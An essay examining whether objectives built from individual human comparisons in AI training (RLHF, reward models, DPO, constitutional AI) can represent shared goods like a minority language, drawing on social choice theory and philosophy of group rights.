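# Whether Preference Aggregation in AI Alignment Can Represent Collectively Enjoyed Goods

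## How individual feedback becomes a model's objective, and what a collectively enjoyed good is

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgments. They ask many people individually which of two replies is better, then combine the answers into a single objective for the assistant. Combining many people's preferences into one ranking, score or objective is called preference aggregation. It works most naturally for things people can judge on their own, such as whether an explanation is clear. Collectively enjoyed goods seem to be different. These are goods, such as a minority language or a shared ritual, that have value for each person only because other people take part in them. Whether an objective built from separate individual judgments can represent such goods is partly a philosophical question and partly a question about how the training works.

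Suppose a developer wants its assistant to serve speakers of a minority language, all of whom also read their country's majority language. It recruits a few hundred of them as raters. Working alone, each rater reads a question about how to answer a letter from the tax office and compares two replies, one in each language. The replies have the same content, but the majority-language one reads smoothly, while the other contains a wrong plural and a clumsy idiom. Every rater reasonably prefers the majority-language reply because it is more fluent, and the developer trains the assistant on these choices. The assistant then tends to use the majority language with such users. Many of the raters may also want their own language to stay in daily use among their neighbours and children, but the developer didn't ask them about that.

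The case is hypothetical, but its premise about fluency is realistic. Anthropic warns in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that "Output quality varies by language." OpenAI, in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the training data as multilingual "with strong English coverage". The case does simplify how the language of a reply is chosen. According to Anthropic, Claude typically answers in the language the user writes in, so in practice the choice would arise mostly for people who mix the two languages, or who write to a machine in the majority language out of habit.

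### From a choice between two replies to a trained model

The method behind the example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers use it because people can recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can write down a rule for it. The developer starts with a model that already produces competent text, has it generate two replies to the same prompt, and asks a person to mark the better one. Some developers instead ask for a ranking of several replies, which they often then split into pairs.

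The result is a long list of choices, whereas training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons. It assigns every reply a hidden score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give A a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of two points about 88%. Adding ten points to every score does not change these chances, because they depend only on the gaps between scores.

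The developer then trains a second neural network, the reward model, to supply the scores. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. For each recorded choice, the training procedure imposes a penalty of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

which is large when the rejected reply has the higher score and shrinks towards zero as the chosen reply pulls ahead. Adjusting the network to make the total penalty small amounts to finding the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most likely.

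People compare only a tiny fraction of the replies that the reward model has to score. Halpern and colleagues point out that the model must generalize to replies nobody rated, to prompts nobody used, and from the sampled raters to a wider population. In the tax letter example, the more fluent reply in every pair the raters saw was also the one in the majority language. Because nothing in the data separates the two features, a reward model could come to favour the majority language itself, even when the minority-language reply would have been just as good.

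In the last step the developer adjusts the assistant itself so that its replies score well. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, the assistant is a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule that gives each possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ some probability, and training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

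The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger $\beta$ weakens this penalty, so training pushes harder toward high reward. If we ignore the practical limits of training, we get the best policy by multiplying each reply's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

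That multiplication can turn a modest preference into a near-certainty. Suppose the starting model produces replies A and B equally often, and four in five raters prefer A. The Bradley–Terry gap is then about 1.39 points. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model produces A four times as often as B, which matches the share of raters. With $\beta = 3$, it produces A sixty-four times as often, so B makes up less than 2% of the combined total even though a fifth of the raters preferred it.

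### Other routes to an objective, and what laboratories use

Direct preference optimization drops the separate reward model. If the best policy multiplies each original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, the developer can calculate a reply's score from the ratio of its new probability to its original one. The developer puts that ratio into the Bradley–Terry penalty and trains the assistant directly on the recorded choices. This method uses the same comparisons as training with a reward model and makes the same assumption about how people choose.

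With AI feedback, a language model compares replies in place of people. In *constitutional AI*, the best-known version, people write a list of principles (the constitution) for the model to apply. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) explains that a feedback model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two replies labelled A and B, and the probability it gives to each label becomes training data for a reward model. In a separate stage, the assistant revises its own drafts using one principle after another. This could matter a good deal for collectively enjoyed goods, since people can mention the survival of a language in a principle but not by clicking on the better of two replies. But somebody still has to decide which principles to include. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself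 the product of aggregation at a higher level, and that applying it takes discretion wherever its principles conflict.

Leading laboratories now mix these methods. Anthropic says it post-trains its September 2026 models towards the values in Claude's constitution, and it also employs crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference, instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data among the post-training data for the Gemini 3 family. The account of training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) focuses on reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, which helps it follow the company's written guidelines and policies. That account does not mention human comparisons, so it is unclear whether OpenAI collects them.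 OpenAI's summary of training content does list users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, and data created by the company, its vendors and experienced professionals.

In these descriptions, none of the three companies states how much weight human comparisons get relative to everything else, so it would be a mistake to treat RLHF as the only source of a current assistant's objective. But RLHF is the part with the most explicit mathematics, and it is the easiest place to inspect how judgments from many people become one score.

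### Why pooling comparisons is social choice

The Bradley–Terry model suits cases where each reply has one true score, which people perceive with some noise. This is often close enough to the truth. If two raters disagree about whether a sum is correct, at most one is right, and pooling many votes is a sensible way to estimate the answer. But raters also disagree because they want different things, and then they have no common score to recover. The four-in-five majority from the earlier example could come from a population in which everyone leans towards A and picks it four times out of five, or from one in which four-fifths always want A and the rest always want B. The model fits the same gap between the two scores either way, but in the second population this settles a conflict between two groups, possibly without the developer noticing.

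Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine differing individual preferences into a collective decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use it openly, because training on data from people who disagree already amounts to a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

Their example shows that the choice of voting rule alone can change the winner. Twenty-three voters rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its votes to those voters' second choices, so A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities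 prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle. The method drops the weakest of these majorities, the one-vote margin of A over B, so B wins.

A better rule would not remove the difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of modest conditions unless it copies one person's ranking. The method must accept any set of individual rankings and return a complete and consistent collective one. It must rank A above B when everybody does. Its ranking of A against B must also depend only on how people rank those two options, a condition that most practical rules give up.

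Reward modelling follows a voting rule, although few developers would describe it that way. Halpern and colleagues show that, in an idealized case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each reply any score, the fitted scores rank the replies exactly as the Borda count would. A reply's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn competitor. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each reply must equal its actual average win rate, since otherwise changing the reply's score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate always rises with the score, so a reply with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

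A reply's rank depends on which replies it was compared with, so the developer's choice of competitors helps determine the outcome. The rule also rewards broad acceptability, which can favour a bland reply over a distinctive one that some raters love and others reject. In practice, the match with Borda is not exact. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, lists reasons why it can fail, including that developers may oversample certain kinds of reply and that different groups of raters may see different pairs. Many developers also reduce the ratings of each pair to a majority verdict before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this data-cleaning step changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head majority contests a reply wins.

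### Private, public and participatory goods

Social choice theory does not specify what people are choosing between, and for collectively enjoyed goods the options need careful definition. Economists classify goods by whether people can be kept from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A loaf of bread is a private good because its owner can keep it from others, and once somebody has eaten it there is none left. Clean air is a public good because nobody in a town can keep the neighbours from breathing it, and one person's breathing leaves as much for everyone else.

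Clean air is a public good that people enjoy individually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* points out that each person breathes as an individual, and that the air's being good for me does not depend on its being good for you. Someone living alone in a valley would still benefit from its clean air.

The last speaker of a language is in a different position, because conversation needs somebody who answers. The legal philosopher Denise Réaume calls such goods participatory. A participatory good consists of an activity that needs more than one participant, and each person's enjoyment of it depends on others enjoying it too. Friendship, team games and convivial parties are other examples. The participants produce and enjoy the good in the same activity, and some participatory goods exist only if people join in willingly. Réaume counts participatory goods as a special type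 of public good. This classification fits only if one considers just the participants, because outsiders can be excluded, as when two people keep a third out of their conversation.

Réaume introduced the category of participatory goods to argue that only a group can hold a right to such a good, if such a right exists at all. James Morauta has objected that an individual could in principle hold one, however unattractive that would be. Using the definition does not require settling this dispute. The definition also assumes less than Charles Taylor's related term, *irreducibly social goods*, which refers to goods that cannot be broken down into the goods of separate individuals. Philosophers dispute whether any such goods exist. A participatory good might consist entirely of what it does for each participant, but its value to each would still depend on the others.

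A language does not fall neatly under one heading. Réaume's claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is only that sharing a common language is participatory in at least some of its aspects. Other aspects look like an ordinary public good. The vocabulary, the grammar and the spelling conventions are there for anyone who has learned them, and one person's use of a word does not use it up. A free online dictionary is public in the same way. Conversation, joking and arguing in the language are participatory. (There are even private goods in the neighbourhood, such as a printed novel or an hour with a paid teacher.)

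A language can have one of these aspects with little or none of the other. A language that scholars have documented thoroughly, with grammars and recordings, but that has no living speakers keeps much of its public side and has lost its participatory side. A language that a few villages speak and nobody has written down has the participatory side but little of the public one. An assistant that wrote the minority language well would clearly add to the public side. Its effect on the participatory side would depend on what speakers went on to do with one another, because a developer can supply text in the language but not other speakers. Speaking a language also leaves it undiminished and, unlike breathing clean air, helps to keep it going.

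In the opening case, each rater compared two texts on a screen, written for one reader with one tax letter. The raters were not comparing collectively enjoyed goods, and in economic terms their task was much closer to choosing between two loaves of bread.

### Expression, elicitation and aggregation

The value of the shared language could be lost from the assistant's objective at several points, and each loss would need a different remedy.

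The most basic question, that of expression, is whether an individual's preferences can express a good that exists only between people. If they cannot, there is nothing about the good in those preferences to collect. The answer depends largely on what a preference is allowed to be about. If people can rank only their own outcomes (this reply or that one, for me), the future of the language is not among the options. If they can rank whole social states, meaning full descriptions of how things stand for everyone, including which practices people share, then a speaker can rank a future in which the village still uses the language above one in which it does not. The *Aggregation* chapter similarly distinguishes private preferences, which concern only a person's own allocation or experience, from "nosy" preferences, which concern what happens to others. Wanting one's neighbours to go on speaking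 the language is nosy in this sense, although the word is a poor fit for a good that one cannot have without the neighbours. Even a ranking of social states may miss something about the good.

Elicitation is the step of asking people for their judgments, and it can fail to record a preference that they hold and could express. Conitzer and colleagues ask who does the judging in RLHF, by what criteria, and how the judgments people express relate to their actual preferences. One familiar way the two can differ is what the *Aggregation* chapter calls the inversion problem, in which tiredness or habit leads people to choose what they do not really want, so their behaviour misleads an observer. The tax-letter case is harder to spot because the raters were attentive and their clicks were sincere. A speaker can, without contradiction, prefer both the majority-language reply to this letter and a future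 in which the minority language thrives, but the developer asked only about the reply. The developer also asked each person alone, which may matter for a good that people value as participants.

A separate question is whether the rule for combining preferences preserves the ones people did express. The opening case is a weak test of this because all the raters agreed. Every standard voting rule follows a unanimous preference, so replacing Borda with another would not have changed the result. The rule matters when speakers disagree. Suppose the developer had asked about the future of the language, and a third of the speakers cared about it intensely while the rest mildly preferred convenience. Counting the speakers on each side could then give the opposite result from adding up the intensity of their preferences. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled choices has no separate parameter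 for how strongly each person feels. The group's share of the wider population matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds it implausible, given the costs, to ignore a linguistic minority's size when considering its claim to have its language provided for in public life. In a pool of raters drawn from a whole country, the speakers of a small language would cast a very small share of the votes.

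## Philosophical arguments about goods that only a group can enjoy

Whether one person's preferences can express a shared good depends partly on what sort of value the good has. Philosophers who write about friendships, parties and languages largely agree that people can enjoy these things only with others. They disagree about whether the value of such a good is anything more than its value to each person who enjoys it. In his 1990 essay *Irreducibly Social Goods*, Charles Taylor argued that it sometimes is.

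### Taylor's case for irreducibly social goods

Taylor argues against the view that "All goods are in the last analysis the goods of individuals." Two doctrines, welfarism and atomism, underlie this view. Welfarism holds that a state of affairs is good only so far as it brings well-being or satisfaction to individuals. Rothfork, in *Notes, Questions & Answers & #7*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, connects the argument with American disputes over federal welfare programmes, but welfarism has nothing to do with welfare payments. Atomists, as Taylor describes them in an essay on liberals and communitarians, explain institutions and collective actions by the properties of individuals and treat any social good as a collection of individual goods.

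Taylor's essay does not clearly define an irreducibly social good. Vuille (2013), in *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social*, a master's thesis on the essay, defines it as a good that cannot be broken down into goods for separate individuals. Vuille tests for this by asking whether calling something good for the group adds anything to calling it good for each member. If it adds nothing, the good is reducible. When four friends hire a car for a holiday, the statement about the group seems to add nothing, since the car could hardly be good for the group while being good for none of the friends. Taylor accepts that many large public projects are also reducible. A dam may protect thousands of people, but its value consists in protecting each of them.

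In Taylor's view, culture makes certain experiences possible in the first place. Waving a hand is what Taylor calls a plain event, which could happen even on a desert island. Greeting a friend across the street with the same movement is a meaning event, because the movement counts as a greeting only against a background of shared practice. The background also limits how people can describe one another. In Taylor's example, no Neolithic farmer in upper Syria could have called a neighbour sophisticated, because the farmers' language did not distinguish people in that way. Many values need a background too. A person can like vanilla ice cream in any culture that has it, but can value authentic self-expression, or relations of frankness and equality, only in a culture where those ideas make sense. Taylor suggests that frank equality would have seemed incomprehensible or even wrong in medieval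 Japan.

Taylor infers from this that the culture is good in itself and not merely useful. A dam is merely useful, because we would lose nothing if some other technology held back the flood instead. But we could not have self-giving heroism, or a certain experience of art, without the culture in which they have their meaning. Taylor argues that anyone who judges these things good must therefore judge the culture good as well. Taylor adds that nobody can have a culture privately. A rich householder with a fanciful technology could protect a single property from the flood with a force field, but no comparable device could supply a culture to one person.

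Taylor's other argument concerns what people share when they do something together. Two strangers on a stifling train can each see that the other is hot. One of them remarks on the heat and the other agrees. Neither has learned anything, but Taylor thinks their experience has changed. Before the remark it was convergent, meaning that each was having it separately. Afterwards it is common, meaning that it exists "not just for me and for you, but for us". Goods can be convergent or common too. Police protection is convergent, even though no individual could afford it alone, because each citizen receives their own security. Friendship is common, because part of what makes it good is that the friends value it together. Taylor denies that we can break down this mutual understanding into my understanding, your understanding and perhaps my knowledge that you understand. If this is right, friendship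 is irreducibly social.

### Vuille's objections and a narrower definition

Vuille finds that none of Taylor's examples fits the definition. To say that our society values generosity is just to say that its members value it, so a description in terms of individuals leaves nothing out, even though generosity may well be a value that only some cultures make available. Vuille also rejects the claim that culture is good in itself. Matter is also indispensable to everything we enjoy, yet someone who enjoys a cup of coffee does not value matter for its own sake. Vuille cites the political theorist Russell Hardin for another criticism of the same step in the argument. Finally, Vuille denies that everyone in a society benefits from its culture, since a despot can deprive people of education and political freedom and run the country's institutions for the benefit of one family.

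A defender of Taylor could reject the comparison with matter on the grounds that we have to mention a culture to explain what makes an act heroic, but can explain what is good about a conversation without mentioning matter. This would show only that we cannot understand the good apart from the culture, not that the culture has any value beyond what it contributes to people's lives. Some evils also need a background of meaning. The humiliation of losing caste, for example, is possible only where people recognise castes. If a culture inherited the value of the good things that depend on it, it would presumably also inherit the badness of the bad ones, and we would still have to weigh what the culture does for the people in it.

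Taylor's argument from friendship is harder to dismiss. Vuille considers two readings of the claim that friends form a "we" who understand something together. On the strong reading, the two friends no longer understand it as individuals, which is absurd. On the weak reading, there is a certain complicity between them, which is true, but the friendship is still a good for one friend and a good for the other. This refutes the idea that the pair is a beneficiary in addition to the two friends. Taylor could accept this and still insist that we cannot say what either friend values without mentioning that the other values it too. Vuille's test of comparing a statement about the pair with a statement about each friend does not address that point, because it concerns the content of what each friend values.

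Vuille builds a new definition on a very similar idea. A good is irreducibly social, on this definition, if its value to each person depends on its value to the others. If everyone concerned except one driver took a pill that made them stop caring about motorways, that driver could still travel quickly and comfortably, so a motorway is a reducible good. But if Jean took a pill that made him indifferent to friendship, Paul would lose his friendship with Jean too. Parties and sporting contests are also irreducibly social. A hurdler who has trained all year gets little out of a race in which none of the other runners is trying.

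Under the full definition, the person must be a participant and not just a spectator, and the others' lack of interest must be noticeable. The loss of value must also come from a change in the thing itself. This excludes fashions, because a person may stop liking jeans when everybody else does, although the jeans have not changed. Finally, the person must judge the thing by the standards people ordinarily apply to things of its kind. Otherwise, parties would not count as irreducibly social if even one pickpocket liked dull parties as long as the guests carried wallets.

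A language fails this test. It is a standard example of what economists call increasing returns to adoption, because it becomes more useful as more people use it. But its usefulness depends on other people speaking it, not on their liking it. Vuille imagines a population that detests its own language and would rather speak another, where the language remains just as useful to anyone who knows it. Likewise, a single Quebecer could still treasure French after all the others came to prefer English for practical reasons. Vuille admits that the new definition loses the political significance Taylor saw in the idea, since Taylor's leading political example was Quebecers' attachment to French.

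The verdict on language depends partly on treating it as a tool for getting messages across. Vuille allows that Facebook might pass the test if people use it more for the atmosphere than for the contacts, and we could say the same about a language. An evening of jokes and stories will be little fun if all but one of the people there are speaking the language unwillingly. The same language might therefore pass the test at home and fail it at the tax office. In both places one person's benefit depends on what other people do, but at home it also depends on how they feel about doing it.

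### Who can hold a right to a participatory good

Legal philosophers came to the same problem by asking who could hold a right to such a good. Their debate is relevant beyond rights because, on a common theory, a right protects some interest of its holder. The debate is therefore partly about whether we can consider one person's interest in a shared good on its own.

Denise Réaume argued in 1988 that a good can be public without being the object of a group right. An industrialist who pollutes a town's air, for example, may well violate each resident's individual right to clean air. But Réaume concludes that any right to a participatory good must belong to a group, since nobody can enjoy such a good alone. This conclusion covers only a right to the good itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on group rights explains, a musician might have an individual right to take part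 in an orchestra, but the orchestra's right to play as an orchestra would be a group right. The rights Réaume has in mind are held against outsiders, who must not interfere with a linguistic minority's use of its language and may have to provide arrangements that allow that use to continue. She does not think the minority may force reluctant members to use the language.

Jeremy Waldron reaches a similar conclusion about what he calls communal goods, such as the conviviality of a party. For Waldron, a person has a right to something when that person's interest in it, considered on its own, is important enough to justify placing others under a duty. But communal goods have "worth to members of the group considered together", so Waldron thinks there is no separate individual benefit that could justify such a duty. Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, objects that this confuses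 a property with the good that comes from it. Conviviality is a property of the party, but it is good for the guests and not for the party. It can be good for a guest even though that guest could not enjoy it alone. This objection seems right, and it counts equally against the idea that a culture must be good for something over and above its members.

Morauta's *Rights and Participatory Goods* (2005) examines Réaume's conclusion in more detail. Morauta defines a participatory good as a joint activity that is itself the good and would be valuable even if nothing else came of it. A building crew's work, by contrast, produces a separate good, the house. Morauta also uses a slightly different theory of rights from Waldron's, on which a right must serve the interests of the person who holds it, but other people's interests can help to justify it. For example, the parent of a severely disabled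 child may have a right to government financial support partly because the child needs the parent to have it.

Morauta then asks what an individual right to a participatory good would look like. One possibility is an actualization right, a right that the activity take place. If I had an actualization right to speak my native language, someone else would have a duty to speak it with me. Two arguments in the literature purport to show that no individual could have such a right.

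The moral argument is that duties to join in would place too great a burden on other people. In one version, a single person's interest could never be weighty enough to justify such a duty. Morauta replies that it doesn't have to be enough alone, because other people's interests can add to the justification. In a stronger version, no combination of interests could justify such a duty. Morauta finds this plausible for native languages and doubts that anyone has a right to be spoken to in their own. But he sees no reason to think it is true of every joint activity, because the strength of people's interests and the burden of the duties both vary.

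The voluntarist argument is meant to show that these rights are impossible, not just unjustified. Participatory goods require willing participants, and nobody can have a duty to do something willingly. Réaume writes that such a duty would involve "the compulsion of that which cannot be compelled". Morauta answers with the case of Stephen, a trumpeter in a jazz trio, who is exhausted, would have to play a borrowed instrument and would much rather stay at home. He turns up only because he has obligations to the trio and to the record label. The trio still improvises as inventively as always, and their playing is a participatory good despite his reluctance. Friendship may well be different, but choir concerts, village ceremonies and children's weekly phone calls to their grandparents often survive some reluctance. Morauta also points out that the voluntarist argument, if it worked, would rule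 out group rights as well, because a group's right that the activity take place would require somebody to have the same impossible duty.

The other possibility is a conditional right, which is a right to take part if enough others choose to. It places nobody under a duty to join in, so neither argument applies to it. Morauta thinks that we all have many such rights, and compares them to the right to marry, which does not oblige anyone to marry us. The value of a conditional right to use a language, though, depends on other people's willingness to speak it, so the last speaker would have the right but no way to use it.

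Morauta's logical point appears sound, but it is compatible with much of Réaume's practical conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an imaginary nation in which only one man has a right that the nation govern itself. The others would live in a self-governing nation only because he was entitled to it. The logic of rights allows this arrangement, but we reject it because it gives one person a say over everyone else's lives that they do not have themselves. On this account, rights to shared goods usually belong to groups because the members have equal standing, and the structure of the goods alone does not determine who holds the rights.

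Goemans (2018), in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, traces the disagreement to the difference between threshold actions, which are necessary to produce a participatory good, and surplus actions, which contribute to it but are not necessary. Suppose a village play has eight parts. If only eight villagers can act, the play needs all of them, so each performance is a threshold action. If another dozen volunteer as a crowd, the play could go ahead without any one of these extras, so their performances are surplus actions. Goemans argues that Réaume is right about threshold actions and Morauta about surplus actions, and that groups as well as individuals should hold rights to participatory goods. In particular, he would give minority languages whose speakers live among the majority standing to sue. The distinction matters for small languages because contributions that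 used to be surplus become necessary as the number of speakers falls.

### The value individualist answer

A group can hold a right even if the good it protects is valuable only because of what it does for individuals. Value individualism holds that everything good is ultimately good for this reason, and some of its supporters, including the philosopher Michael Hartney, think it rules out moral rights held by groups. Peter Jones, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on group rights, disagrees. He distinguishes a corporate conception of group rights, on which the group has moral standing of its own, from a collective conception, on which the members jointly hold a right that none of them holds alone. Only the corporate conception requires a group to matter apart from its members.

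The collective conception comes mainly from Joseph Raz, who sets three conditions for a collective right. Some interest of human beings must justify placing others under a duty. That interest must be one that individuals have, as members of a group, in a public good. The interest of any single member must not be enough to justify the duty. To illustrate how interests can add up, Jones describes a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in a network of safe walkways would not oblige the city to build it, but the interests of all the pedestrians together might.

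A person could enjoy a walkway alone, but Jones extends the reasoning to goods that nobody can enjoy alone, such as a common culture. Jones argues that the interests that justify the right are still those of the several people whose good is at stake, even though each can have the good only along with the others. Jones therefore rejects the common assumption that the interest in a collective good must belong to the group as a single entity. If Jones is right, we can accept everything Taylor says about how a culture makes friendship or frankness possible without giving up value individualism, because we can still hold that these things matter because of what they do for people.

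This is compatible with thinking that groups are real. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that organised groups can be agents with attitudes of their own, and Dwight Newman holds that groups can have interests beyond the combined interests of their members, but all three think that what ultimately matters is how things go for individuals. Miodrag Jovanović is closer to Taylor. He argues that national, linguistic and religious groups can have value independent of what they contribute to their members' well-being. The disagreement with Taylor is therefore about where value lies, and showing that groups exist or act cannot settle it.

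Raz's approach has limits. Jones notes that dropping a weak player may be in a football club's interest, and that the player shares this interest only as a member. Adding up what the members want for themselves would get this case backwards. Joint rights also belong to whoever is in the group at the time, so strictly speaking the holder changes whenever somebody joins or leaves. Jones thinks this makes little practical difference as long as the members' interests stay much the same. It may matter more for a language, since those with the most to gain from its survival may include people not yet born. A value individualist can accept this, because they are individuals too, but has to count them even though nobody can ask them what they prefer.

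Raz holds that the size of a group can affect both whether it has a right and how weighty that right is. Réaume is among those who resist this view, partly because many philosophers value rights precisely because they protect individuals against the sum of other people's interests. If interests simply add up, large groups will tend to have stronger claims than small ones, which gives minorities reason to worry.

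### Minority-language schooling in Canada

Canadian law gives individuals a claim that depends on numbers in just this way. Section 23 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, adopted in 1982, gives certain parents the right to have their children educated in the language of their province's minority, which is English in Quebec and French in the other provinces. Parents qualify mainly through their own first language or schooling. The right to publicly funded instruction applies only where there are enough children of qualifying parents to warrant it, and the right to separate school facilities has a similar condition.

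In *Mahe v. Alberta* (1990), a case brought by French-speaking parents in Edmonton, the Supreme Court of Canada read these conditions as a sliding scale. A small number of children might warrant some instruction in French, and a large number a separate French school board. The Court found that Edmonton had enough children to warrant a French school and guaranteed seats for the French-speaking minority on the existing board, but not a separate board.

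Each parent holds this right as an individual, yet a family living far from any other French speakers gets nothing from it. This is very close to Raz's third condition, since one family's interest does not justify the expense but the interests of many families do. The right also resembles one of Morauta's conditional rights, because a child can go to a French school if enough other children will. The Charter adds a duty on the province to pay for the school, but places no such duty on the neighbours, who need not speak French or care about it. Marmor thinks a right to a culture can properly go no further than this. In his view, a duty to provide the culture itself would require people to share certain values, which conflicts with their freedom to choose their own. He thinks a minority can, however, fairly claim the material conditions in which its culture could flourish. A classroom with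 a French-speaking teacher is such a condition, and the pupils remain free to decide whether to speak French to one another at break.

The Court also decided that the relevant number is how many people would eventually use the service. That number lies somewhere between the known demand, meaning the families who had already asked for a French school, and the total number eligible. Known demand leaves out parents who will not ask for a school that does not exist, and the total includes children whose parents prefer English schools.

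Existing demand can be misleading. Suppose that forty families in a town are eligible for a French school, and that each would choose it if at least twenty-five other families did, but would not put a child in a class of three. If an official asks which families want to enrol in the present tiny class, almost none will say yes. If the official asks which families would enrol in a school with thirty others, all forty will. Both surveys record honest individual preferences, but the shared good shows up only in the second, because its question mentions the other families.

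### Implications for learning from individual preferences

If Taylor is right, an AI system that learns from individual preferences cannot capture a group's common understanding of something as a good, even with more raters or a better voting rule. A developer could ask every speaker of a minority language about every possible future for it and receive complete, honest answers. Those answers would still leave out the speakers' common understanding of their language as a good, because on Taylor's account that understanding is not a combination of what separate people think.

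If Raz and Jones are right, individual preferences can capture goods of this kind. On their view, the language matters because of what it does for each speaker, and speakers can say that it matters to them if they are asked about the language itself and not only about an AI's reply. The developer would also need to combine the answers in a way that gives proper weight to interests too slight to count for much individually. Vuille's proposal adds a complication that an individualist can readily accept. If the language's value to each speaker depends on what the others do or feel, a speaker's answer will often be conditional, and a single fixed score would misrepresent it.

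On balance, the individualists' case is more convincing. Taylor shows that many goods would be unintelligible without culture, but those goods could still matter only to individuals. The argument from friendship is stronger, but it establishes only that each friend values something that includes the other's attitude, and one person's preference can be about another person's attitude. The harder problem for a developer is then likely to be getting people to state such preferences, since a choice between two replies gives them no opportunity to do so.

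## Whether individual preferences can express a shared good

Someone who wants a language to survive wants other people to speak it, teach it to their children and answer when a neighbour uses it. Economists have been able to represent such preferences since 1950, when Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* set out the framework behind his impossibility theorem. That framework provides the best argument that one person's preferences can express a shared good.

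### Ranking whole social states

In Arrow's framework, people rank social states, not just their own bundles of goods. A full description of a social state includes what each person owns, how much each person works, and collective activities such as municipal services and "the erection of statues to famous men". Speaking a language together can count as one of these activities, so a speaker can rank the language's survival above its disappearance.

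People may rank states for any reason. One person might consider only how their own income compares with everyone else's, while a believer in equality might consider how equal incomes are. Arrow calls a ranking *tastes* if it reflects only the person's own consumption, and *values* if it also reflects their wider standards. He admits the line is blurry, since the pleasure of seeing a neighbour's well-kept lawn is psychologically close to the pleasure of having one's own. Markets respond only to tastes, but he thinks social choice should start from values, which include "the highly important socializing desires". A speaker's attachment to a language seems to involve both, since she enjoys the conversations herself and may also think it good that other people have them.

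The framework assumes that a person can compare any two states. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt this, because some options are good in such different ways that neither seems better, yet they don't seem equally good. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. A family deciding whether to leave its village for a city where the children will lose the language could be in the same position. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow. Being unable to compare options is a problem for preference models, but it isn't specific to shared goods, since people can be just as unable to compare two careers.

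The rankings also leave out strength of feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow thought there was no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. If the options are varied enough, a ranking can still show how much a speaker cares about the language relative to other things she cares about, such as whether she would accept a longer school run or a higher local tax to keep it. We can't infer from her ranking whether her attachment outweighs a neighbour's wish for convenience, but that is a problem with combining preferences, not with expressing them.

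Arrow points out that his notation treats all preferences alike. Formally, someone's dislike of factory smoke on their own land looks the same as their distaste for other people's religion on another continent. A speaker's wish that her neighbours go on talking to her in their language would also look the same as an outsider's wish that they stop. Arrow answers that deciding which preferences should count is itself a value judgment, so the notation cannot settle it.

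### A utility function with other people in it

We can make this case more precise with a utility function, which gives each state a number so that preferred states get higher numbers. For person $i$, let

$$u_i = v_i(x_i) + b_i\,a_i\,g(m_i)$$

The first term is private and gives the value of the person's own circumstances $x_i$, such as how easily they can deal with a letter from the tax office. In the second term, $a_i$ is 1 if the person uses the minority language and 0 if not, and $m_i$ is the number of *other* people who use it. The function $g$ is zero when nobody else uses the language and rises with each additional speaker, and $b_i$ measures how much the person cares about having others who use it.

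Suppose that using the majority language is worth 4 points in convenience, and using the minority language is worth 3 points for each other person who uses it. If nobody else uses the minority language, the majority language wins, 4 points to 0. With one other minority-language speaker, the majority language still wins, 4 to 3. With two, the minority language wins, 6 to 4.

This reversal means that the function is not separable across people. A separable function is a sum of parts, each of which depends on only one person's situation:

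$$u_i = f_1(s_1) + f_2(s_2) + \dots + f_n(s_n)$$

If a person's utility had this form, switching languages would bring them the same gain or loss whatever anyone else did. But in the example, switching goes from a loss to a gain as others join in. Rescaling can make some functions separable, as when taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, but it cannot remove this reversal because it never changes which of two options ranks higher. The score for using the minority language therefore depends on what others do.

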